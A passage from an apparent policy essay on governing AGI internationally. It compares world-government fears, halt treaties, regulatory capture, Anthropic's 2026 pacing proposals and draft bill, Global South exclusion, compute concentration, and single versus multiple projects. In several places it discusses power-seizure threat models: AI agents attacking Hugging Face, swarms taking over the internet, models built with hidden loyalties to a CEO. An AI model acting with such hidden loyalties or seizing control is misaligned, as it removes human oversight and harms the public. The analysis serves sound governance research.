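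Caplan's estimate of 5% covers a thousand years, ten times as long as the 80,000 Hours estimate of less than 1%. If the risk were spread evenly, his figure would be about half a percent per century, which is also below 1%. The two estimates don't cover exactly the same events, and Caplan called his a guess. In a post for Econlib (2008), he said he had never lost a night's sleep over the risk.

In an extract in Econlib's *What the Future Holds*, he argues that a totalitarian regime can last only if each generation of leaders hands over to successors who still believe in it. If the regime shuts out foreign ideas, it falls dangerously behind freer countries, but if it lets them in, its next leaders may lose faith in the system. China, for example, moved towards a market economy under Deng Xiaoping after Mao's death. A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma, because there would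 be no freer country to compete with or learn from.

People harmed by a world government also could not "vote with their feet" by moving abroad, according to the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government*. An AI treaty would create this problem on a smaller scale. A scientist whose research the treaty banned could not continue it in another country, but someone fleeing high taxes or brutal police could still emigrate.

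Caplan thought the history of totalitarianism showed that governments underrate moderation and inaction. That lesson is hard to apply to AI, because companies would keep building more powerful systems while governments did nothing. In *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, Hughes (2008) gave a more general reply to people who stress the dangers of government: anarchy is dangerous too, and the world can have too little governance as easily as the wrong kind.

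*The Time of Perils* (2025) argues that, according to several leading theories of international relations, humanity will probably come under a world system of governance if it avoids extinction, and that such a system would make extinction much less likely. But the system it describes is a set of institutions and norms that could settle disputes and build trust between great powers. That could be much looser than the world state Caplan feared, and it might leave plenty of independent countries for dissidents to flee to.

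*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* defends liberty against another argument for stronger global control, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom imagines an invention that would let almost anyone destroy a city. Governments might then have to watch everybody constantly, perhaps through cameras and microphones worn around the neck. They would also need a global authority that could force every country to take part, since plotters could work from any country that refused.

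Bostrom doesn't conclude that governments should build this system. He says that surveillance could protect dictators from revolt and that a captured world government might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way. A commenter on the essay says it wrongly presents him as recommending positions that he only analyses. The commenter adds that better vaccines or protective equipment might stop an engineered disease without mass surveillance.

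Current AI proposals would begin with far less surveillance, though governments might extend it to ordinary computers as training became more efficient. Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical and legal capacity to stop AI development on demand, before they decide whether to use it. Bostrom's warning about surveillance systems held in reserve also applies here, because a later government might use the switch for other purposes. The switch would not let that government read people's messages, but the threat to cut off a country's chips would be very powerful if the country's economy depended on AI.

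### Which proposals the objection affects

The table compares the main proposals as their designers describe them.

| Arrangement | Insiders use AGI to take power | Outsiders depend on the body's goodwill | It grows into a world government |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | A serious risk, with one secretive project and no legal rivals | Yes, and most member countries would too | Possible if its systems came to run much of the economy |
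| Intelsat for AGI | A serious risk, though founders would watch one another and China might remain a rival | Yes, especially once the project had superintelligence | Possible after a very fast intelligence explosion |
| MIRI's halt treaty | No, while the halt lasts | Yes, for chips and permission to do research | Unlikely at first, but monitoring could spread |
| The UN convention proposed by Glenn's panel | No, unless a later protocol created a shared laboratory | Only slightly, since countries could refuse protocols | Unlikely |
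| A "CERN for AI" without a monopoly | A smaller risk, since other developers would remain | Only slightly | Very unlikely |

Even under the halt treaty, a government could misuse the models that existed when the halt began. A system like Mythos might help a president spy on opponents or break into their computers, though the president would still need many people to run the country. If governments ended the halt by letting only a shared global project exceed the limits, as in one option Finke considered, the objection that its insiders could keep the power would apply again.

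The danger would remain if countries rejected an international project. The head of a private AI company could also build hidden loyalties into its models, although a government could raid the company if it found out in time. Barnett and Scher don't rate the risk of a lasting bad outcome as low in any scenario they compare, including a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage one another's AI.

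## The objection that leading companies and great powers would shut others out

International control could also entrench power without a coup. A halt like the one MIRI proposes would preserve the lead of whoever was ahead when it began, and a licensing scheme could do the same by making newcomers ask permission to catch up. Nobody would have to break a rule, and the leaders might support the limits because they were sincerely afraid of what they were building.

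### How rules can protect the companies they cover

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape a regulation to serve themselves. The simplest way for a rule to serve large companies is to be expensive to follow. Suppose an annual safety audit costs $20 million. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year, but 40% for a start-up that takes in $50 million. The audit might force the start-up to close, even if the rule is sensible and applies equally to both.

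The leading companies also know more about AI than the officials who write the rules. A regulator that has never trained a large model has to ask someone what a good safety test looks like, and the obvious people to ask work at the companies with the largest models. They will probably describe the tests they already run. If the regulator then requires those tests, rivals have to copy them, even if they have a cheaper method that works just as well.

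A rule that required developers to monitor their models after release would in effect ban open models, which anyone can download and change. A company that sells access through its own servers can watch for misuse and withdraw a faulty model, but a developer that has released a model's weights can do neither. A ban may be right for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, but it would also remove some of the cheapest competition to companies that sell closed models.

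Capture would be harder to undo in a treaty than in a national law. A legislature can repeal a bad law by majority vote, but both the United States and China would have to agree to any change in MIRI's draft treaty. A company with enough influence over either government could keep a rule in force worldwide.

The proposals would affect the leading companies differently. MacAskill's project would hire existing companies as contractors, so today's leaders would probably benefit most. MIRI's halt would stop the leaders from improving their models but would also protect them from new rivals. MAGIC would shut every company out of frontier development, so the leaders would have little reason to lobby for it.

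### The calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for frontier companies to improve their models more slowly (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI research and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He wanted every frontier company to admit outside evaluators. He also wanted companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

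Amodei acknowledged that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law treats rivals who agree to hold back their products as a cartel. He also wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". That statement fits either view of his motives, because an agreement would let developers be careful without falling behind and would also help whoever was ahead stay ahead.

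*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours and that Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the general direction. *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (PBS News, 2026) described the warnings as running into "political intransigence in Washington".

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down by themselves and stop asking for anything in return, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Sacks would rather let people sue over harmful products than have the government approve models in advance. He says in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that fear of AI "is becoming a panic". His challenge is partly fair, since Anthropic was free to slow down alone. But a less careful rival might then have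 taken the lead, and lawsuits are a poor remedy for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth.

Some supporters of strict regulation distrust the companies' version of it. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying no regulation is needed, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei is sincere but says all his proposals benefit Anthropic. The company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale.

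Karpf's best argument is that evaluators working inside a company would not stay independent of it. Banks accept supervisors in their offices because the government requires it and can fine them. An evaluator who sits in Anthropic's office, does the same work as its employees and earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for a job there. If evaluators earn similar salaries, Karpf expects the money to come from people with a stake in the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron and failed to stop its fraud.

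### Anthropic's draft bill

In October *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Officials who knew that a model could help make a biological weapon, but knew of no plot, might struggle to prove that the harm was imminent.

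The leak of its AI bill put Anthropic on the defensive (Gold, 2026, *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*). Hashim (2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*) writes that the bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now, and that business interests seem to have won out over safety. Anthropic promised to rewrite part of the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

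Sacks attacked the bill for nearly the opposite reason. In a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he objected that it treats any model above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP as frontier AI and would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". The figures in MIRI's paper support him. By those figures, 1,000 H100 chips cost about $30 million and could reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations in roughly four months. A well-funded start-up could do that for a tiny fraction of what OpenAI or Anthropic spends.

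Sacks and Hashim could both be right. A law that required paperwork from many companies but almost never let the government block a model would suit a market leader well, because the paperwork would mostly hurt its smaller rivals.

*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a competing bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, avoids much of this problem. It covers only models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and its heavier duties depend on the developer's size. According to Policy Gradients, a "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on development. It must publish a safety framework and hire an auditor to check its compliance with that framework. Only "very large" developers need a licensed organisation to judge whether the framework is good enough. The start-up with $30 million of chips would face neither kind of audit.

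The bill is less clear about open models. It counts the original training run together with any later modification, so a small firm that adapted a very large open model might technically have made a frontier model.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers instead of particular models. This would protect newcomers well, but it could miss a small company that builds something dangerous, which will become easier to do as training gets more efficient. It could also miss the small downloadable models that safety advocates have long worried about.

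### The November plan and the companies' replies

On 30 November Amodei asked Congress to pass a law. His plan, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), includes risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and limits on how fast AI may improve AI. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The government could also block a model's training or release.

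Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". According to VandeHei and Allen, he said it imposes fixed costs "that big labs can absorb", especially when they sell a single family of models, but "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses use. A bank might adapt one open model into fifty internal tools, and it would be absurd to require a separate risk assessment for each. That is a good reason to assess the original model and exempt minor changes, but a much weaker reason to exempt a new model from a big lab such as Anthropic.

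Amodei says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. He also asks for policies that would not help a company seeking protection. In passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says that states should be free to set stricter safety rules in most areas, and that a company that obeys the new law should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. Requiring evaluators would also answer part of Karpf's objection, though Congress would still have to decide who pays them.

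This position was more demanding than the October draft. Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, had defended the draft by saying it put older ideas into legal language because lawmakers wanted to see that. He said it left out some of what the company wanted, partly because the ideas about pacing were so new. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, was unpersuaded, arguing that a company that circulates a bill is telling lawmakers what it would accept.

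OpenAI's leaders published a memo on 30 November asking for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. Each company would have to prove that its safeguards work before crossing the next threshold. An earlier OpenAI proposal described preemption, the overriding of state laws, in far more detail than the methods for measuring danger or the bodies that would assess it, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). That looks self-interested, although a preemption clause is also much easier to write than a reliable test for dangerous AI.

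### Telling concern from self-interest

A company gives better evidence of concern by accepting a disadvantage alone than by publishing essays. Anthropic recently delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks and pushed back its release schedule. If its nearest rival was a month behind, Anthropic could have lost the lead. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it had other reasons to wait, such as late deliveries of chips, but the evaluators now working inside the company might be able to.

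Private lobbying is also good evidence, because a company has less reason to perform for the public there, so the October draft counts against Anthropic. A next draft that matched Amodei's November essay would count in the company's favour.

A freeze helps the leading company at the expense of those behind it, so a company's position when it asks for one helps show whether it is sincere. Amodei testified to the Senate in favour of regulation in July 2023, well before Anthropic took the lead that Karpf describes, which is some evidence that he is. It would be stronger evidence if Anthropic fell behind and he still wanted strict limits.

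But knowing Amodei's motives would not show whether his plan was good. A rule can ruin competitors or save lives whether the executive behind it is frightened or cynical. Legislators can judge the rule itself by checking how large a company must be before the duties apply, and whether a newcomer with a cheaper safety method could meet them. Capture is therefore a better objection to particular drafts than to controlling AGI at all. If the companies were trying to capture the regulators, they had made little progress, since Congress had passed no new law in the eleven weeks after the September essay.

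### Owners and renters

Amodei would slow American companies but keep the export controls that limit China's supply of chips. Critics in poorer countries warn more broadly that if the world caps AI development now, a few countries will own advanced AI and everyone else will have to rent it.

In *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies*, an essay in Pakistan's *Express Tribune*, Ahmad (2026) compares AI to the nuclear technology that President Eisenhower offered to countries willing to accept American oversight. Washington could take the technology away, and Pakistan's nuclear ambitions brought the country decades of sanctions. Ahmad thinks the United States now offers AI on the same terms, inviting countries to build "sovereign" AI but on American chips and models and under American rules.

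Ahmad's best example is a US Commerce Department order that barred foreign nationals from using two frontier AI systems that universities and companies abroad already relied on. The department soon restored access, but a hospital that relied on an American model for diagnoses would have good reason to worry about another order. Ahmad adds that the US has reversed its rules on selling chips to China within months, which makes it hard for any country to plan a health system or a research programme around American technology.

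This is an argument against depending on one government, and it could support international control. A treaty could forbid the United States from cutting off a Pakistani hospital unless other countries agreed. But the existing proposals would do little to help. Under MacAskill's plan, Pakistan would depend on a group of countries instead of one. The project's members would decide whether Pakistan was in good standing, and if they decided it wasn't, it would lose its income and its access to AI.

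China presents itself as the alternative. Ahmad reports that 29 countries have signed on as founding members of China's World AI Cooperation Organization, and that President Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in training courses and seminars over five years. That is about 1,000 places a year for the whole developing world, too few to create many AI laboratories. China's open models offer something closer to ownership, because a country can keep running its copy even if it falls out with Beijing. But it would still depend on others for chips, and probably for its next model.

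At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Mongolia's former president, Nambaryn Enkhbayar, objected to early rules. "Governance is not about regulating at the very beginning," he said, according to *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen, 2026). He wanted countries to have a chance to benefit from the technology first. Xue Lan, who had served on Glenn's UN panel, called at the same event for an international consensus and compatible national rules to keep global governance from fragmenting. Pakistan voiced much the same fear as Enkhbayar when it warned the UN that September about "gatekeeping".

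Enkhbayar's advice is sensible for ordinary uses of AI. A Mongolian company developing a translation tool should not have to satisfy rules written for OpenAI. The advice works less well for AGI, because the danger to Mongolia would come mainly from systems other countries built. If the world waited for every country to catch up before setting limits, the limits would come too late to prevent that danger.

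#### What a cap would take away

Most poorer countries could not build a frontier model now even if they were free to. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* points out that many of them already have heavy public debts and little money for costly AI industries, and argues that helping businesses use existing AI is a better opportunity. A cap would therefore do these countries little harm in the next few years, provided they could still buy or download good models.

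The loss could grow over time. At the slow end of the estimates Barnett cites, the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, if chip prices stayed the same, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $4 million in five years, which many governments and universities could afford.

A fixed cap on computation would let latecomers catch up, because the leaders would be stuck under the same limit. The MAGIC proposal would instead lower the limit as training became more efficient, so that latecomers could never repeat what the leaders had already done. For the gap between countries, this tightening could matter more than the cap's initial level. It is also the part of the proposal that safety advocates have the most reason to keep, since a dangerous model remains dangerous when it takes less computation to train.

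### Who already takes part

The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence examined seven leading AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries had joined none of them. Nearly all of these countries are in Africa, Asia and Latin America. The initiatives date from 2019 to 2024 and include the OECD's principles and the declarations from the safety summits at Bletchley and Seoul. Seven countries had joined all seven initiatives: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States. Another 68 had joined some.

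| Regional group | Countries in none of the seven | Countries in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 48 | 54 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 | 54 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 | 33 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 | 23 |
| Western Europe and others | 0 | 29 |

Only G7 members could have joined all seven initiatives, because one was a statement by G7 ministers, so the figure of seven reveals less than it seems to. The count also leaves out regional efforts, UN resolutions and a UNESCO recommendation on AI. But these limitations do not easily explain the absence of 48 African countries from every initiative on the list.

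Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that only a few states take part continuously in the main efforts. Companies and campaigners attend too, but governments decide the agenda and negotiate the commitments, so a country whose government stays away can't rely on its companies or charities to represent it. The countries left out have lost little direct power so far, because most of the initiatives produced principles and declarations that no company had to obey. They would lose far more if the same few states wrote a binding cap.

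### Whether talk of AGI serves a narrow group

A small group can also gain influence by deciding which dangers governments discuss. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp complain that AGI and superintelligence get too much attention. They take long-term risks seriously, but object to treating AGI as inevitable. In their view, once people assume it is coming, they discuss how to align it and stop asking what kinds of AI they want and who should build them.

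The complaint is partly about money and access. Open Philanthropy is a funder with roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good. It has given $336 million to AI safety research, and its fellowship programme placed a fellow with Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. The placement shows that the funder had access to an important office, but not that the fellow changed any policy.

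Müller and Spielkamp also think extinction is a convenient risk for companies to worry about, because it threatens their profits only if AI escapes control, at which point profits would no longer matter. Complaints about discrimination or data centres' water use could cost companies money now. This argument is strong against a company that funds safety research while resisting every rule, but weak against MIRI's treaty, which would cut the value of the leading companies as soon as governments signed it.

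Their criticism of the mathematics is stronger. If someone multiplies a 1% chance of extinction by an almost infinite number of future people, the result will outweigh any present injustice. But the case for controlling AGI doesn't depend on counting future generations. A 1% chance that everyone alive today will die amounts to about 80 million expected deaths. They are still right that all such estimates, including the 1%, are only opinions.

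The complaint that AGI has taken over the agenda applies more to Washington than to the UN, where, by Bengio's account, most members of the Scientific Panel worry more about present harms.

### What excluded countries could gain

Supporters of international control reply that poorer countries are already shut out, and that leaving AI without international control would not change that. The UN's Scientific Panel warned in July 2026 that AI's rapid and uneven spread may worsen global inequality, and it proposed a shared framework for responsible development, according to the Irish Examiner's *Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns* (2026). Glenn's panel argued that these countries would also share the harm if AGI went wrong.

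Few of these countries could restrain the companies alone. Mongolia has about 3.5 million people, so losing its Mongolian customers would have little effect on a company. Mongolia could ban a dangerous model and still be harmed by someone who used it elsewhere. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence argues that rules must cover the whole world to prevent a race to the bottom, and that control of AI by any one state will look less realistic as the technology spreads.

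Poorer countries could also gain a say in the decisions, but only under some of the proposals. They would form a majority in a UN convention with one vote per country. They would have no vote under MIRI's draft, and under MacAskill's plan they would have a vote only if they bought shares.

Less powerful countries would have the most bargaining power before they signed. A halt would fail if a few countries with cheap electricity hosted data centres that inspectors could not enter, so the great powers would need their cooperation. They could demand votes or guaranteed access to AI in return. But MIRI's draft agreement would allow members to bomb a dangerous data centre in a country that refused to join, which would make refusal a risky way to bargain.

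## Keeping AGI development in several hands

Many people who fear a monopoly on AGI would rather leave the work with several developers than give it to one shared project. Rivals can restrain one another, but how much protection this gives depends on the number of independent developers and how long they would stay evenly matched. A monopoly shared by governments would concentrate power more than five evenly matched companies would, but it might spread power more widely than a race that one company wins.

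### How concentrated AI development is now

About 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the share owned by Chinese companies at just over 5%, partly because it leaves out smuggled chips. By Epoch AI's count, the five American firms with the most AI chips own 71%, up from 63% in early 2024, and Google alone owns about 25%.

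OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power, while Google uses much of its own for search, advertising and cloud customers. Chip ownership therefore doesn't show how much computing power each company uses to build frontier models. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of how much the five leading American developers were using at the end of 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents.

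| Developer | Chips in use (millions) | 90% range (millions) | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Its parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Rented from Google and Amazon |
| Meta | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Its parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Its own data centres |

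No developer had a large lead in computing power, and the ranges for the top two overlap so much that either could have been first. But the five developers are less independent than the table suggests. Google competes with Anthropic and also supplies it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for chips in SpaceXAI's data centres. A company that rents chips to a rival could weaken that rival by refusing to renew the contract.

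The five together probably used less than half of the world's working AI chips, and OpenAI and Anthropic used 15–20% between them. Development could become much more concentrated even without a treaty. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic started at 20% and quadrupled their computing power every year while the world total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration, and chip production might not keep up.

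American developers have built every frontier model since 2023, as measured by Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. Since January 2026, the best models with openly released weights have been about four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI. Many people who could not train such a model can therefore run one that is only slightly out of date, but they still depend on a few developers for the next one.

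### One Western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares merging the West's AGI projects with keeping them separate. The research note came out before MacAskill's proposal for an international project and is less favourable to centralisation.

Merging the projects would end racing between Western companies, though teams inside the merged project might still compete. It would also remove the companies' competitive reasons to look for flaws in one another's systems, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products for customers who can tell which products are safer. Regulation might reduce dangerous racing while keeping these benefits, so the gain from a merger could be small.

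Merging the projects could help or hurt the United States in its race with China. A merged project could pool the five developers' chips, about 6.1 million at the end of 2025, which is three and a half times what OpenAI had alone. OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, so pooling would provide a one-time gain equal to about eleven months of that growth. But the merged project might lose much of the gain to bureaucracy and a narrower range of ideas, and China might respond by merging its own projects or blockading Taiwan. American leaders who had justified the merger as a way to beat China would also find it harder to stop work at the crucial moment.

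Forethought guessed that China's response would cancel most of the benefit. That looks less likely given that China can pool only the chips it has, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. But Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier despite having far fewer chips, so an American project with more chips might not gain a much longer lead.

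Merging the companies would have mixed effects on security. Thieves would have fewer security systems to attack, and one large project could spend more on each. But if the project had more staff and buildings than all the separate companies combined, spies would have more ways in, and its model weights would be more valuable to steal. Forethought concludes that merging would do more to stop small groups from stealing the weights than to stop China, which has the resources and the motive for a serious attack. The government could also provide strong security for several companies, or require it of them, without merging them.

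The effect on power is easier to predict. Companies that compete for customers have to sell good systems soon and at a reasonable price. A monopoly could keep its best systems for itself, leaving everyone else less able to resist it. Fewer outsiders would have the skill to notice if its AI was secretly loyal to someone. A single project would also be closer to the government, since a president has more time for one project than for five.

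A charter could reduce these dangers. It might let many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, and forbid the project from funding political lobbying or investing in the media. But the project's leaders could later drop such rules, whereas a company with competitors loses customers if it stops offering a good service. Forethought had seen no plan that would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its checks and balances.

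Forethought tentatively concludes that merging the Western projects would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. It says it could easily be wrong, because separate companies might prove impossible to secure or governments might fail to regulate the race between them. The conclusion also depends on the likelihood of a disaster from misaligned AI, which Forethought puts below 10%. Someone who puts it at 50% should care more about the ability to pause and might reasonably prefer one project.

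The verdict does not directly apply to the international proposals, since MacAskill's project would answer to several governments and MAGIC's ban would end the race with China. Forethought thinks the number of projects matters less than whether the chosen arrangement is done well or badly. For example, a merged project could do only the initial training and safety testing, then share models nearly as capable as its best with several companies.

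### Open global investment

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes leaving AGI development to companies but letting people and governments all over the world own shares in them. He thinks the present arrangement is already fairly close to this, so he advises widening shareholding and resisting plans, such as nationalisation, that would narrow it.

In the fullest version, the company would be listed on a stock exchange, and its board would meet more often and have more resources for internal oversight than an ordinary board. Foreign governments and their citizens, including those of America's rivals, could buy shares, up to perhaps 20% for any one country. The host government, probably the United States, would set safety rules and could stop the company from developing or selling a dangerous system. It would promise not to nationalise the company,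 impose punitive taxes on it or force foreign shareholders to sell.

Bostrom prefers this to a new international body because property law is well tested and investors already trust it. Companies could also start immediately, whereas governments might take years to agree on a treaty. Rivals who owned part of the leading company would have less reason to sabotage it or take reckless risks to overtake it. However, Bostrom does not expect China to give up its own projects in exchange for shares.

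The model works with one company or several, and Bostrom does not favour either. Several companies would keep prices down and limit each other's power but would have less time to pause for safety. To support a single company, the United States might subsidise it, hold back its competitors and let it buy them. The company would then be a monopoly with many shareholders, and most of the arguments against a merged project would apply to it.

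#### Who could own shares and who would vote

Bostrom argues that global shareholding would be less unequal than a project owned by the United States, which has 4.2% of the world's people. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. He estimates that the world's stock ownership has a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92. An American project would have one of about 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake in it, because everyone else would have none.

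This argument is fair against nationalisation but weak against an international project. If the 9% of the world's people who live in MacAskill's nine founding countries had equal stakes, the same formula would give about 0.91, which is within Bostrom's range for global shareholding. The real figure would be higher, since the United States would hold most of the votes. But the estimate for shareholding is probably too low as well, because founders and early investors own far more of the leading AI companies than a typical shareholder could buy.

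Votes could be much more concentrated than profits. Bostrom's example has three classes of share, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes. Anyone could buy the first class. Only citizens of countries that accepted a framework for responsible AI could buy the other two, and founders might receive the third. If founders held 1% of the shares, all with 1,000 votes, and everyone else held shares with one vote, the founders would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom would like both profits and votes to be widely spread, but founders who wanted to keep control would have a strong reason to insist on shares with extra votes.

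Many small investors would not vote, because they own shares through funds whose managers vote for them. Three asset managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about a quarter of the votes in the large American companies in the S&P 500. Bostrom compares this to citizens delegating decisions to elected politicians. But people with no savings, who can still vote in elections, have no shares for a fund manager to vote.

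#### People without capital

People who could not afford shares would receive no dividends, but they might gain from cheaper products, charitable programmes, and public services paid for by taxes on the company's profits. Bostrom notes that governments, churches and charities could buy shares on their behalf.

The sums might be small for a poor country. Suppose the government of a country with 100 million people invested $1 billion in a company worth $1 trillion, and the company's value then rose tenfold. The stake would be worth $10 billion, or $100 per person, and at one vote per share it would carry 0.1% of the votes. Under MacAskill's plan, by contrast, countries that accepted its conditions would receive part of the project's equity without buying it.

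Bostrom also considers whether AI might create so much wealth that a tiny gift from one generous owner could make everyone rich, though he warns that this may not happen. If it did, people without shares would live very well but still depend on the owners' goodwill.

#### What the host government could take

The United States can already control a private company without owning it. It can order defence contractors to prioritise its work, place officials in their factories, restrict what they tell foreigners, and block or limit foreign investment. It could use similar powers to take an AGI company's best systems for itself while the shareholders still owned the company.

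Bostrom suggests several defences, including treaties, overseas data centres and foreign holding companies. He relies most on self-interest, because politicians and wealthy people in many countries would lose money if they owned shares and the government seized the company. He thinks an AGI company would need such allies more than a weapons manufacturer does, because it might make huge profits, employ few people and be blamed for putting others out of work.

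The same allies could make the company harder to restrain when there is good reason to. A year-long pause for safety would hurt its share price, so investors might fight it as hard as they would fight nationalisation. Rules against expropriation would protect them from a greedy government but might slow a government that had discovered a plot inside the company. Bostrom would let the government halt dangerous work, so that company and government would each have a veto. In an emergency, it would be difficult to keep the power to halt work separate from the power to seize the company.

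Some critics object that wide shareholding would reward founders and early investors for increasing the danger to everyone. One reply is that they invested under the existing rules, and that confiscating their gains afterwards would be unfair. Governments could still tax very large gains more heavily, which would partly answer the complaint about money but would not reduce the founders' voting power.

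Other critics say the model changes too little, since selling shares to investors around the world would not make a dangerous system safe. Governments would still have to add safety rules. Bostrom accepts this and describes share ownership as only half of the arrangement. The model is therefore compatible with licensing, and even with a temporary halt, but it gives governments no new reason to agree to either.

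### Whether the first project would decide what follows

Keeping several developers may achieve little if the first one to build AGI can gain a permanent lead over the others. MacAskill and Hadshar argue that the first project could become a world government. Their argument also applies when there are several developers, because by the time rivals reached AGI, the leader might already have superintelligence and be able to stop them.

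A lead matters more the faster AI improves once the leader's AGI takes over the research. Suppose the leader is four months ahead and its AGI doubles the pace of progress. In those four months, the leader will make progress that would have taken eight months at the old pace. If the pace rises tenfold, it will make forty months' worth, roughly the distance between GPT-4 in 2023 and the best models of late 2026. At fifty times the old pace, even a three-week lead would amount to almost three years of progress.

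Forethought names two conditions besides speed. Rapid progress would have to last long enough for the leader's systems to become far more capable than everyone else's, and the leader would have to keep improving them without much outside help. OpenAI and Anthropic currently fail the second condition because they rent their chips from companies that could cut them off. A leader that needed new chip factories or power plants would also have to wait for people to build them. Google is better placed because it owns many chips, but it also relies on outside manufacturers.

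There is some evidence that AI is taking on more of the research. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, has been doubling about every month. But heavy use does not show how much faster the research goes, and a company may soon run short of chips for experiments.

#### Why shareholders might be the wrong rulers

Forethought argues that if the first AGI project is likely to end up ruling, a company should not run it. Corporate boards are not designed to govern countries. A chief executive with AGI could outwit the board or stop obeying it. Even if the board kept control, the largest shareholders would hold political power, and they would probably represent a small part of society. This is a serious objection to open global investment. Bostrom intends that proposal mainly for the period before superintelligence, but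 the founders could still have most of the votes when that period ended.

Government control of AGI would not necessarily be safer than company control. MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, concede in a footnote that it might concentrate power further, because governments have fewer checks on them than companies do. They also expect a government to take over any private project that seems about to become extremely powerful, probably in haste and without involving its allies. Several companies could then become one national project even if none of them had won the race.

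One argument for a coalition rests on a simple calculation. Suppose each democratic leader has a 20% chance of wanting to rule as an autocrat. If one leader controls the project, the risk is 20%. If four leaders would all have to agree to a takeover, and their intentions are independent, the risk falls to 0.16%. This calculation makes MacAskill's plan look safer than it is, because the United States could make most decisions alone under that plan.

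Having several developers makes a takeover less likely only if they can restrain one another. Suppose four company heads each have the same 20% chance of wanting to seize power. If any one of them could block a takeover, all four would have to take part, and the risk would again be 0.16%. If only the winner of the race could seize power, the risk would be 20%, the same as with one company. If any of the four could do it alone, the risk would be 59%, the chance that at least one of them wants to.

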